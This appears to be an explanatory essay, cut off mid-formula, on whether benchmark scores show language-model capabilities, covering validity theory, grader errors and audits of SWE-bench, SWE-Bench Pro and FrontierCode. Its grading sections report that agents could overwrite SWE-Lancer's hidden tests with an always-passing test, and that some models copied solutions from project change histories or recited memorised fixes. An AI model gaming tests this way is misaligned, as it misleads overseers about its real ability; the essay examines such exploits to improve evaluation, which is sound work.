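# Benchmark scores as evidence of what a language model can do

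## Benchmarks, scores and capabilities

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, called items, with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers use benchmarks to compare artificial intelligence (AI) systems, especially large language models, which are programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next word. People now use these models to answer questions, draft documents and write software. A model's score on a benchmark is usually the share of items it passes.

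Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, traces benchmarking to the late 1980s, when DARPA, the American defence research agency, adopted it. Researchers split a body of data in two, trained a system on one part and reported its accuracy on the other. The result supported only a claim about the system's accuracy on more data from the same source. Developers now publish scores when they release a model, companies consult them before buying, and regulators look to them for signs of what a model could do. Few of these readers care about the individual test items. They want to know, in Kearns's example, whether a system can do mathematics, because that bears on whether it can file taxes or teach children. Kearns observes that researchers mostly skip the inference from score to ability and report a benchmark result as if it were the ability.

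### How people make and run a benchmark

An imaginary school science test includes the question "Which gas do plants take in from the air to make sugar?" The options are (A) oxygen, (B) carbon dioxide, (C) nitrogen and (D) helium.

The choice of topic for that question fixed the construct, which is the ability that the makers say the benchmark measures. Here the construct might be knowledge of school science. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) breaks a benchmark down into the construct, a task that stands in for it and a metric that scores the task. In GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the construct is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to word problems, and the metric is whether each answer exactly matches the stored answer.

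Next, the makers of a benchmark need items. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, and most of these drew on more than one source. Makers wrote new items by hand for 43.3% of the benchmarks, reused data from older benchmarks for 42.6%, took material from human exams and other existing sources for 38.2%, and used language models to produce items for 31.2%. Whatever their source, the items are a small sample of the questions that could be asked. The makers also have to decide what counts as a correct answer. The plant question needs only a letter in an answer key, a question that asks for an explanation needs a marking guide, and a programming task needs tests that run the submitted code.

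Engineers write software called a harness to give the test items to a model. The harness puts each question in a prompt, perhaps with the instruction "Answer with one letter", sends the prompt to the model, and extracts the letter from the reply. It also sets how many tries the model gets, how long it may run, and whether it has tools such as a calculator or a web browser. A model's output is usually partly random, so the same item can get different answers on different runs.

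The grader (whatever decides whether an answer passes) then compares the letter with the key and records 1 for a match or 0 otherwise. The score is the average of these ones and zeros. Bean and colleagues found exact matching in 81.3% of the benchmarks they reviewed, a language model as judge in 17.1%, and human ratings in 13.0%. Some benchmarks combine these methods. Blind guessing earns about 25% on four-option items, so a score of 30% on them is barely above chance.

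A single benchmark score depends on many design decisions. For example, in *A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science*, Schroeder, Ambarwati and colleagues (2026) used an Anthropic model to write questions and answers for the Next Generation Science Standards, an American curriculum framework. They aimed for about a hundred items in each of twelve areas, split between recall, conceptual understanding and application. Automatic filters removed near-duplicates, unsuitable questions and questions at the wrong reading level. For the middle-school set alone, the pipeline rejected 4,433 candidates and wrote replacements. Three other models then checked every answer and its fit to the standards, and the team dropped the 45 items on which they disagreed, leaving 1,078. Nine models answered each item three times from a shared prompt, and a judge model graded the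 answers, with half marks available on everything except recall. Blank answers, errors and refusals scored zero.

OSS-120b was one of the three models that vetted the answers and also one of the nine under test. The set excluded any item whose stored answer OSS-120b rejected, which may have given it a slight advantage. A former science teacher later reviewed the items and found that they did not perfectly match the standards, although the three models had approved them.

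The same marks can be averaged in more than one way. Schroeder and colleagues report one average that weights every question equally and another that weights every science area equally. A model that got 81 of 90 physics questions and 5 of 10 biology questions right would score 86% on the first and 70% on the second. They also report results for the first run alone and for a majority vote over three runs. If the runs are independent, a model with a 90% chance of passing an item on any one run has about a 97% chance of passing it by majority vote.

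Makers must also decide how much of a benchmark to publish. Most benchmarks are public, so outsiders can rerun the test and check a result. But public items can end up in the text that developers use to train their next model, so some makers hold back a private split, a portion of the items that only they can see and run. Outsiders then have to trust that the hidden items and their answer key are good. Leaderboards, tables that rank models by their scores, give developers a reason to show only their best results. Kearns cites a finding by Singh and colleagues that selective reporting of commercial models' results had distorted comparisons on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes.

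### Performance and capability

Benchmark scores record performance, which is what a model did on given items under given conditions. Capability is what a model can reliably do over a range of tasks and conditions. Performance is evidence of capability, though sometimes poor evidence.

In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky separated competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, what the speaker actually says. Somebody who blurts out "I swimmed yesterday" still knows how to conjugate the verb. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that anyone who compares people with machines needs the same distinction. In his best example, babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity. Yet when psychologists show them objects floating in mid-air, they stare longer than they do at objects resting on a surface, as if surprised.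 Firestone concludes that the babies know about gravity but are too clumsy to show it when they handle toys.

To find out whether a failure reflects a missing competence, researchers can remove the suspected obstacle and test again. Sometimes the failure persists. Chimpanzees raised among people do not learn to speak, but the shape of their throats could be the reason, so researchers tried to teach one, Nim Chimpsky, sign language instead. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which made it safer to conclude that the competence itself was missing.

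A multiple-choice format can produce part of an apparent difference between machines and people, as an example from Firestone shows. Some image-recognition programs, which can only choose from a fixed list of labels, label a patch of patterned noise "crossword puzzle". This seems like an error no person would make, but when Zhou and Firestone made people choose from such a list, they agreed with the programs more often than chance would predict.

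Competence in this sense is something inside the system, the rules and states that explain its behaviour. Nobody can yet read these off a large language model in full, so engineers tend to define capability by behaviour. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) has a compact version. Take a range of questions and a range of prompts, score the model's answers with some measure m, and average over both. The capability is present if

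E[m(M; q, p)] ≥ τ,

where M is the model, q a question, p a prompt and E the average, provided that the result stays well above the baseline τ and that small changes of wording do not upset it. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) similarly treats capability as a stable pattern over groups of similar items. It warns against reading much into a single failure, which may come from an unlucky run, an ambiguous question or a fault in how the software picked out the answer.

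But a model can have a high average score without having the ability being tested, and two philosophers, Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin, built their account of model capabilities around this problem. They imagine a man called Kevin who sorts genuine Ming vases from forgeries without a mistake because he has seen all of these vases before and remembers the labels. Although Kevin is perfectly reliable on these vases, he cannot detect forgeries.

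Harding and Sharadin's remedy is to count a model as able to do a task if there are some conditions, such as a particular prompt or way of sampling its words, under which it would reliably succeed if it tried. A model is "trying" if aiming at the task is the best explanation of its output, which implies nothing about will or intention. To test for this, they propose changing the input and checking that the output changes when the difference matters to the task and stays the same when it doesn't. For example, a program that is really adding 23 and 34 gives a new answer when 23 becomes 24, but the same answer when the word "plus" replaces the sign. An evaluator discards the answers that fail this test and measures the success rate on the rest. If very few are left, the evidence is weak.

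Harding and Sharadin concede that the test has limits. In translation, nearly any change to the input matters, so there is little to hold constant. It is also unclear how much an evaluator must reword a question before a memorised answer stops helping. A harder problem is a model trained so effectively against hate speech that no prompt could make it produce any. Perhaps the model would still succeed if it tried, but most people would say that training had removed the ability. Harding and Sharadin can fix this by requiring that some action practically available to the model would lead to success, but this makes their account less simple.

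The two accounts also differ on prompts. Harding and Sharadin ask whether a model succeeds under any suitable conditions, whereas *The Master Key Hypothesis* averages over prompts. A model that succeeds with only one phrasing in ten therefore has the capability on Harding and Sharadin's account, but may well fall below the threshold when results are averaged. *The Master Key Hypothesis* calls such capabilities latent, meaning that a better prompt or steering the model's internal activity can bring them out, whereas absent capabilities require further training.

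### Where score and capability come apart

Suppose a model's training data included the plant question and its answer key, and the model returns "B" because "B" followed that text. The grader records a pass, but in Firestone's terms this is good performance without the competence it seems to express. Harding and Sharadin's test also detects this, because the model still answers "B" when carbon dioxide becomes option D.

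Some benchmarks are meant to test memory. A test of school knowledge, for example, is meant to check whether a model has stored facts such as that plants take in carbon dioxide. Memory becomes a problem when the score is used to support a claim about something else, such as reasoning, or about questions the model has not seen. Even pure recitation can be useful. Harding and Sharadin grant that Kevin could earn his living with an auctioneer who handled only vases Kevin had already seen.

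A model might instead reply "Plants absorb carbon dioxide" and leave out the letter. The harness then finds no letter, and the grader records zero. The model is like the infant with clumsy hands. It would pass under a slightly different prompt, so on both accounts the failure is evidence of a problem with the test conditions, not of a gap in the model's knowledge of plants. Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service in the United States, made the same point about spelling tests in 1975. A pupil who fails a dictated test may be deaf or may not have been paying attention, so the result shows that the pupil did not spell the words but is not enough to show that the pupil cannot.

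Evaluators could keep changing the prompt until the model passes, and end with a prompt that contains the answer. The clause about trying rules out this extreme case, because copying is then the best explanation of the output. But the clause does not help a buyer judge a model that needs a prompt no ordinary user would write. The buyer needs to know what the model can do in the conditions in which people will actually use it, and Harding and Sharadin allow for abilities that are relative to such a setting.

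Capabilities are harder to judge when a model uses tools. Suppose a model gets 48,317 × 90,266 wrong on its own but right with a calculator. Harding and Sharadin treat the model as the core mathematical function and the software around it as part of the conditions. Read literally, their definition implies that this model can multiply, because it reliably does so when it has a calculator. Firestone's distinction treats competence as internal knowledge, which suggests that the model lacks competence in multiplication. It knows only when to multiply and which numbers to send, and the calculator does the arithmetic. Harding and Sharadin leave room for a similar answer, since they suggest that it makes sense to speak of a new model once the added software is complex enough.

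It makes sense to attribute a benchmark score to the whole system tested, meaning the model with its harness and tools. If the model had a calculator during the test, the score still applies for a buyer who gets the calculator too, but it will be much too high for one who doesn't.

So a score can be too high or too low, and the errors can partly cancel out. Suppose a model can work out 70 of 100 items for itself. It loses 10 of those because of a strict answer format, but recites memorized answers to 15 leaked items among the other 30. Its score is 75%, close to the 70% it can work out. Relaxing the format would raise the score to 85%. Keeping the strict format but replacing the leaked items with new ones of the same difficulty would lower it to 60%.

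### Validity belongs to a reading of the score

A model could score 75 under any of these explanations, so telling them apart takes further evidence. Validity is how well evidence and argument support a stated interpretation or use of a score. It is a property of the interpretation, not of the test. A high score on the school-science items might be good evidence that a model knows most of the curriculum but almost no evidence that it can tutor a twelve-year-old. Schroeder and colleagues present their scores as evidence of performance, not of competence, and want future benchmarks to cover interactive feedback to pupils.

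Psychologists took some time to arrive at this way of speaking. Intelligence testers used to define a test's validity as its correlation with some outside result, called the criterion. Cronbach and Meehl (1955) explained in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* why this definition was not always adequate. A tester with a good criterion can check scores against it, either at the time or later, and one who can define the full set of relevant tasks can show that the test items sample it properly. But often neither is available, or neither fully captures the quality being tested, and the tester then has to defend a claim about a construct. Cronbach and Meehl were writing about people, so they defined a construct as a postulated attribute of a person that is reflected in test performance.

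Their example is a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. Using the test to predict sweating requires no interpretation. Claiming that it measures proneness to anxiety does, because it might measure academic ambition instead. But scores also correlate at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and at 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, and hardly at all with social class or vocational aims. That pattern fits anxiety much better than ambition. Someone who builds a benchmark to measure reasoning is in much the same position.

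In 1989, Messick combined earlier ideas about validity into one framework, which was broad and hard to apply. He treated validity as a single judgement of how far evidence and theory support the inferences and actions that people base on test scores. That judgement centred on the construct, and he wanted it to include the social consequences of using the test.

Kane's *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013) set out a more workable procedure, which he had been developing since the early 1990s. The tester writes out the intended claim as an argument, including every inference and assumption that leads from the answers to the conclusion, then checks whether the argument is coherent and complete and whether its assumptions are plausible. A more ambitious claim rests on more assumptions, so it needs more evidence.

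Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) reject this account of validity. In *The Concept of Validity*, they argue that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the results. A thermometer is valid by this definition because temperature exists and changes in it move the mercury. On this view, validity is a property of the test, and correlations and interpretations are at most ways of finding out about it.

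Applied to language models, their view raises the question of whether "reasoning" names any one thing in a model, and whether differences in that thing produce the differences in scores. This question is easy to put off under Kane's view. If some models score higher mainly because they saw the items in training, a reasoning benchmark fails the causal condition, however well its scores agree with those of other benchmarks. Ruling out such a benchmark is a strength of the view, but the condition is hard to check, and many interpretations of scores do not depend on it. Someone who only wants to predict how many similar questions a model will get right does not need a theory of what exists inside it. Kane's method is the better place to start because it can handle both modest and ambitious interpretations, but Borsboom's question arises again as soon as an interpretation names an ability.

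### From a score to a claim in five premises

Kane's inferences come in a fixed order, and *Validation of educational assessments*, a primer on the approach, gives the assumption behind each. Scoring assumes that the mark captures the key aspects of what the test-taker did. Generalisation assumes that the total reflects performance across the test domain. Extrapolation assumes that it reflects meaningful performance in real life. The last two are easy to confuse. *Reflections on a framework for validation five years on* (2015), an article from the exam organisation Cambridge Assessment, separates the tasks that the exam might reasonably have included from the wider domain beyond them. In a driving test, inferring how someone would drive on another route through the same town is generalisation, and inferring how they would drive on a motorway at night is extrapolation.

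Language models call for two additions. Candidates in a human exam have seldom read the paper beforehand, whereas a model may have trained on a large part of the public internet, benchmark items included. The field calls this contamination. Also, claims about models tend to name a general ability, so the step from the items to that ability deserves a line of its own. The argument then has five premises:

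1. Scoring: a pass means that the model did the task, and a fail means that it did not.
2. Sampling: the score would hold for new items of the same kind.
3. No prior exposure: the model had not met the items or their answers in training.
4. Construct: the items measure the ability that the claim names.
5. Transfer: the ability carries over to the target domain, the tasks outside the benchmark that the claim is about.

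People often make claims like "The model scored 80% on 500 coding tasks, so it can do a programmer's bug fixing." Many such claims are based on SWE-bench, a benchmark of bug reports from public software projects. In this example, the model passed 400 tasks and failed 100.

The scoring may be wrong if some of the 400 passing fixes don't work, or if the grader rejected sound fixes among the 100 failures. If 20 of the passes left the bug in place and every failure was genuine, the model fixed 76% of the bugs. Sampling matters because the score could differ on another 500 tasks that the same makers collected in the same way. If the tasks come from only a few projects, the score may be a poor guide even to other tasks of the same kind. Prior exposure can also raise the score. If the model had seen the solutions to 100 of the tasks and passed all of those, it passed 300 of the 400 that were new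 to it, or 75%, which is the better estimate for a new bug.

The construct premise can fail even when every answer is marked correctly. For example, if most of the bug reports name the faulty file, the tasks call for small edits at a known spot and hardly test the search for a cause, which is much of what people mean by fixing bugs. The transfer premise concerns the programmer's actual job, where reports may be vague, the code may be private and many times larger, there may be no finished set of tests to confirm the repair, and a colleague has to accept the change.

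If a premise fails, the model may still be an excellent bug fixer, but the 80% score is no longer a reason to think so. Premises can also fail partly, and some claims don't depend on all of them. The claim that the model passed 400 of these 500 tasks with this harness requires only an honest count. The claim that it would correctly solve about 80% of new tasks like these requires sound scoring, representative sampling and no prior exposure to the tasks. Calling what it does "bug fixing" also requires that the tasks measure that construct, and claiming that it can do a programmer's job requires that the ability transfer to that job. A company that sets a pass mark, a score above which a model may change its code without review, is also deciding what the model should be allowed to do.

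## Scoring: whether a pass means the task was done

A grader can pass incorrect work (a false positive), which raises the score, or fail correct work (a false negative), which lowers it. Every common type of grader makes both errors.

### Four kinds of grader

If an answer key contains a wrong answer, a model that answers correctly is marked wrong. FrontierMath is a set of 350 very hard mathematics problems. In a second version, its makers corrected 135 of them and removed another 12, according to the agency Digital Applied (2026). Scores then rose for all models while the rankings stayed similar, so the original key had probably marked correct answers wrong.

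Even when the answer key is correct, the software that compares it with the model's reply can mark the reply wrongly. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) lists the usual faults in tests of agents, which are models that use tools to work through a task in many steps. Suppose the plant question asked for the name of the gas instead of a letter. A grader that requires the whole reply to match "carbon dioxide" fails a model that writes "CO2". A grader that looks for those words anywhere in the reply passes "not carbon dioxide", as well as a reply that lists every gas the model can name.

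In programming benchmarks, each test runs the submitted code on some input and checks the result, so a bug that appears only on other inputs goes undetected. KernelBench, a benchmark of code for graphics chips, varied the numbers in its test data but never the data's shape or memory layout. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points. Tests can also fail correct code, for instance by requiring an error message whose exact wording the task never specified.

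Human judges can recognise a good answer that nobody foresaw, but they are slow and expensive, and they disagree. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked maintainers of three public software projects, who decide which code changes to accept, to review 47 changes written by people. The projects had already added all 47 to their official code. METR did not tell the maintainers where the changes came from, and they accepted only about 68%.

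A language model can judge free text quickly, but it makes odd mistakes. In WebArena, which tests agents on websites, some tasks have "N/A" as the reference answer, and the judge model accepted an empty reply for them. Zhu and colleagues want evidence that a judge model is consistent and agrees with people before anyone relies on it.

### How SWE-bench grades a bug fix

SWE-bench is useful for studying these errors because several groups have checked its grading by hand. Its tasks come from 12 public projects written in the programming language Python and hosted on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Users there report a problem in an "issue", and a programmer who wants to fix it submits a pull request, which contains a patch and often new tests. Each SWE-bench task is based on an issue that programmers had already resolved in this way.

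For each task, the harness restores the project's code to its state before the human fix. The model gets that code and the text of the issue, but not the tests, and writes a patch. The grader then runs two sets of tests, as OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains. The "fail-to-pass" tests failed before the human fix and passed after it, so they check whether the bug is gone. The "pass-to-pass" tests passed before and after, so they check whether the patch has broken anything else. A patch has to pass every test in both sets to count as solving the task.

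Programmers wrote the fail-to-pass tests to check one particular fix, which the model can't see. In one issue, someone complains that scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, ignores a setting called "copy". The programmers who resolved it decided after some discussion to retire the setting and show users a warning. The hidden test requires that warning word for word. A model that made the setting work would fail, and so would one that retired the setting but worded the warning differently.

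In 2024, OpenAI and the makers of SWE-bench tried to remove such tasks. OpenAI had 93 programmers check 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. Three of them rated each task from 0 to 3 on how vague the issue was and how likely the tests were to reject valid fixes. OpenAI dropped a task if any of the three gave it a 2 or a 3, or reported another major problem. The programmers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests, and 68.3% failed the check overall. OpenAI published 500 of the rest as SWE-bench Verified, keeping as many of the long tasks as it could.

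OpenAI's GPT-4o model scored 16% on the original SWE-bench and 33.2% on the new, filtered set. The new set had a larger share of quick tasks, which could explain part of the rise. But scores also rose among tasks of similar estimated difficulty, as one would expect if the filter had removed impossible tasks and not just hard ones. So the original benchmark probably greatly understated what the model could do.

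The programmers rated every task on whether its tests might reject good work, but they had only an open comment box for reporting tests that were too easy to pass.

### The audits of 2026

By early 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified had reached 80.9%, and progress had slowed. To find out whether the remaining failures were due to the models' limitations, OpenAI had at least six experienced engineers examine each of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious flaws in the tests or description for 59.4% of these tasks.

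In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too narrow, meaning that they required details a correct fix did not need. One of these tasks comes from pylint, a program that checks Python code for mistakes. The issue is a request for a diagram tool to show the types that programmers have declared in their code. The hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the original fix happened to add but which is not named in the issue. A patch that solves the problem without creating this function fails because the test file won't load.

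In another 18.8% of tasks, the tests were too wide, checking for work the description left out. In one example from sympy, an algebra library, the original pull request fixed three issues with a function that finds roots in modular arithmetic. The task describes only one, a missing root at zero, but the tests cover all three. OpenAI often saw models fix the described issue and then fail the tests for the other two. The remaining 5.1% of tasks had various other faults.

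The 59.4% is the share of flawed tasks among those OpenAI audited, which it chose because a strong model struggled with them. That comes to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500 in the whole benchmark. The 16% is still well above an earlier estimate of 5% to 10% by the research organisation Epoch AI.

The same flaws matter more as models improve. GPT-4o scored 33.2%, failing 334 tasks, and the 82 flawed tasks could account for at most a quarter of those failures. A model that scores 80.9% fails about 96 tasks, and the flawed ones could account for most of them.

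An audit that starts from failures will mostly find tests that are too strict. If a test accepts incorrect patches, models pass it and the audit doesn't examine it. Zhu and colleagues cite a study by Yu and colleagues that examined passes and found that agents had passed 5.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified without a correct patch.

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks that also come from the history of real projects. In July 2026 it also retracted that recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks. An automated filter examined the instructions, tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then investigated each flagged task by running tests and reading the project's code, and a researcher made the final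 judgement. This process found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the 731). In parallel, five engineers reviewed each flagged task, and their review found 249 broken tasks (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the public tasks are broken.

The audit found many familiar faults, but also tests that checked too little and descriptions that pointed models towards the wrong behaviour. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example from the OpenLibrary project. The instructions call for a single space but the hidden test requires two, so a model that follows the instructions fails.

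OpenAI had a reason to dislike SWE-Bench Pro. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, scored only 31 points on it with the GPT-5.5 model, compared with 64 to 84 on other tests. But the tasks are public, so anyone can confirm a mismatch between one space and two.

The best score on those public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model can earn at most 70 points from the sound ones, so at least 10.3 of the 80.3 points came from broken tasks. The model passed about 587 tasks. The engineers' count leaves 482 sound tasks, so at least 105 of the passes were on tasks they considered broken. The agents' count leaves 531 sound tasks, so at least 56 of the passes were on broken tasks by that count. These figures are minimums because they assume that the model passed every sound task.

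A model can pass a broken task in several ways, all of which count as passes in the 80.3%. If the tests check too little, a half-finished patch can pass. If they are too strict and require a detail the task doesn't state, the model may guess it from the style of the surrounding code, which is a real skill. The model may already know the answer, as OpenAI got several models to recite original fixes from SWE-bench Verified. It may also look the answer up. According to The Decoder, the analytics firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its coding index after finding that some models had copied the solution from a project's change history.

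### What an imperfect grader does to a score

The effect of grading errors on a score depends on three numbers: the share of tasks that the model really did (the true rate), the share of right answers that the grader accepts, and the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The formula is

observed score = true rate × share of right answers accepted + (1 − true rate) × share of wrong answers accepted.

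Suppose a model does 90% of the tasks correctly, and the grader accepts 80% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. The model would score 0.90 × 0.80 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.725, or 72.5%. A perfect model would score 80%, and a model that got everything wrong would score 5%.

Anyone who knows the two acceptance rates can calculate the true score. Subtracting 5 from 72.5 and dividing by 75, the difference between the two rates, gives 90%. But estimating those rates means checking a sample of both passes and fails by hand. The audits that started from failures give little information about wrong answers that the grader accepted.

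If the acceptance rates are the same for every model, the ranking stays the same but the gaps between scores shrink. Models with true rates of 90% and 80% would score 72.5% and 65%. The corrections to FrontierMath fit this pattern, since they raised the scores and left the rankings mostly unchanged.

But the rates may differ between models. Suppose a second model really does only 80% of the tasks, but tends to name its functions the way the original programmers did, so the tests accept 95% of its right answers. It scores 77% and beats the better model. This seems to happen in practice. Zhu and colleagues report that 24% of the top 50 positions on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard were wrong because of weak tests.

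### Tests that reward doing nothing

Some graders are so lenient that an agent can pass without attempting the task. τ-bench tests customer-service agents, and 38% of the tasks in its airline section are deliberately impossible, such as a request to change a ticket that doesn't allow changes. The agent is supposed to refuse, so the grader checks that the booking records are unchanged. Zhu and colleagues point out that an agent that returns nothing passes all of these tasks. It scores 38% on the section, while an agent built on GPT-4o scored 35%.

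In a sense the do-nothing agent got the right result, because the ticket stayed as it was. But an airline needs an agent that can look up the rules and tell the customer no, and the grader scores that the same as silence. The GPT-4o agent didn't necessarily earn its points by staying silent, but a score near 38% on this section is no evidence of skill, just as 25% is no evidence on four-option questions. In their checklist for benchmark makers, Zhu and colleagues call for comparisons with suitable baselines, and a do-nothing agent is very easy to run.

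In SWE-Lancer, a test of programming jobs, agents could reach the archive that held the hidden tests. The archive had a password, but an agent could list and overwrite the files inside without it. The agent could therefore replace the tests with one that always passes and score 100% without doing any work. CVE-Bench tests whether agents can break into websites. One kind of attack makes a database pause, and the grader counted it as successful if the pause command appeared in the database's log, without checking that the command had run. This error overstated performance by 32.5%.

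Outdated checks can also make scores too low. OSWorld, which tests agents on everyday computer tasks, relied on live websites. The sites changed after its makers wrote the checks, which broke 13 of the 46 tasks in its web browser section and understated one agent's performance by 28 percentage points.

Zhu and colleagues found that seven of ten popular benchmarks had flaws in how they judged outcomes, and that seven had tasks an agent could pass without the relevant ability or fail despite having it. Agents could exploit these flaws but did not always do so. Still, it is much easier to fix such flaws before a benchmark is released than to correct for them afterwards. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) follows Zhu and colleagues' checklist in a benchmark that asks agents to improve on published machine-learning methods. Its makers keep the agent away from the final test data and have a separate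 agent compute the score. Another agent checks each run for signs of cheating, and they compared its verdicts with human judgement.

### Code that passes the tests but not review

On most software projects, a person decides whether a patch is good enough to merge. METR has twice compared such decisions with test results. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large public projects. It passed the original programmers' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff read 15 of its patches and found none that could be merged without changes.

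Four of those 15 patches had passed all the tests. One of the four still got the core function wrong. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had missing or poor documentation. METR roughly estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a patch that had passed, about a third of the time the original programmer had spent on the whole task. Four patches is a tiny sample, and both projects have unusually high standards for documentation and testing.

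In the 2026 study, which was larger, four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. METR counted any patch that failed the automatic tests as a rejection. Because the same maintainers had accepted only 68% of the human patches, METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68, so a model with a raw rate of 34% would get 50%. After this adjustment, the models' acceptance rates were still about 24 percentage points below their SWE-bench scores. Maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

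The adjustment assumes that reviewers are as strict with good AI patches as with good human ones, which is hard to verify. Some reviewers may have recognised the human patches, since these were already part of their projects. That would have raised the human baseline and made the models look worse. But METR told the reviewers to ignore missing tests, which favoured the models.

Maintainers rejected some of the passing SWE-bench patches because they failed to fix the bug or broke other code, and those passes were false positives. They rejected others for being verbose or ignoring the project's conventions, and many of these may have fixed the bug. The rejections therefore don't show that half of all SWE-bench passes are false positives. Rejections of the second kind count against the scoring only if the claim is that the model can produce work a project would accept, rather than that it fixed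 the bug.

METR also checked whether the tests rejected valid patches. Maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a valid patch among them for only one issue. OpenAI found serious flaws in 59.4% of the hard tasks, but this much higher rate may partly reflect how it chose and judged them. It picked tasks that a strong model kept failing, and its engineers looked for tests that would reject working code. METR used a stricter standard, counting a rejection as unfair only if a maintainer would have merged the patch. METR's sample was also very small.

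The models had one attempt each and no feedback, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after review, so METR does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the gap may differ for current models.

### A stricter grader

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, built a benchmark around whether a maintainer would accept a patch. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing FrontierCode* that more than 20 maintainers wrote tasks for their own projects and spent over 40 hours on each task. The grader combines tests with other criteria, some of which a language model judges. Some criteria are "blockers", meaning that a maintainer would refuse a patch that failed them. A patch that fails any blocker gets zero.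 Otherwise, its score is a weighted share of all the criteria it meets.

Several parts of this grader address errors that the SWE-bench audits exposed. A language model adapts the hidden tests to the names in the submitted patch before they run, so that good code doesn't fail over a function's name. The grader checks the agent's own tests by running them on the old, broken code, where they should fail. Each task's author also tries to pass it with a deliberately bad solution, then writes a valid solution that differs from the official one to see whether the grader accepts it. In version 1.1, runs that had consulted online sources containing the solution also scored zero, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*.

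Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, draws on 55% more projects and has 43% more blocking criteria. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5%, down from 54.6% on version 1.1. A patch that fails a blocking criterion scores zero and the rest can earn partial marks, so the score is not the share of patches that a maintainer would merge. For example, a model that cleared the blockers on 60% of tasks and averaged 75% of the marks on those would score 45%. Since no patch can earn more than full marks, Opus 5.5 must have cleared the blockers on at least 45.5% of tasks.

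A stricter grader also risks failing good work. In one FrontierCode task, the model has to write a helper function for printing warnings and use it for every warning in the program. Claude Opus 4.8 used the helper for the first line of long warnings and the old method for the remaining lines. The program printed the correct output, but the patch failed a blocker because a later change to the helper would affect only the first line of a long warning.

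This looks a little like the pylint case, where working code failed over the name `get_annotation`, which nothing in the issue pointed to. But the FrontierCode task did ask for the helper to be used throughout. A model could probably have worked out the requirement from that, so the blocker seems fair, if harsh. Version 2.0 puts more weight on requirements that the agent has to infer, and for each one the task writers have to judge what a model could reasonably work out.

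Outsiders can't easily check those judgements, because Cognition keeps the tasks private. Lu and colleagues report a false positive rate 81% lower than SWE-Bench Pro's, but elsewhere they give the same figure for grading errors of both kinds. Cognition also sells a product in the field it is measuring. The design clearly improves on reusing old tests, but someone outside Cognition needs to check the claimed error rate.

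### Using models to find the flaws

OpenAI argues from its audits that benchmark flaws are easier to find than they were even recently, because models can now inspect the descriptions, tests and attempted solutions in far more depth. There is good evidence for this. Agents did much of the work in the SWE-Bench Pro audit. One of Cognition's agents found a security hole in a project's official code while checking tasks for FrontierCode 2.0, and Cognition reported it to the maintainers after human review.

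But the agents were less thorough than the engineers, especially with tests lenient enough to let incomplete work pass. The engineers judged that 9.4% of SWE-Bench Pro tasks had such tests, and the agents 4.1%. An auditing model may also overlook the same unusual case as the model that wrote the patch, and so miss both the bad patch and the weak test. And since the engineers saw only the 286 tasks that the automated filter had flagged, nobody knows how many broken tasks the filter missed.

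OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro in February 2026, in the same article that described its predecessor's flaws, and retracted the recommendation five months later. Models that are good at auditing should improve the next benchmark, particularly if its makers use them before release. They can also help repair an old one, but its published scores stay wrong until someone reruns the tested models on the corrected tasks.

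## Sampling: whether a score holds for new questions of the same kind

Even with perfect grading, a score only measures how a model did on the items it was given. A different 500 bug reports, collected in the same way, would probably have produced a score a little above or below 80%. The sampling premise is that the difference would have been small.

### What a random sample supports

Suppose the makers of a benchmark drew its 500 items at random from a very large pool, each draw independent of the rest. The standard error is the typical distance between the score on such a sample and the score the model would get on the whole pool. For items marked pass or fail, it is

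standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n),

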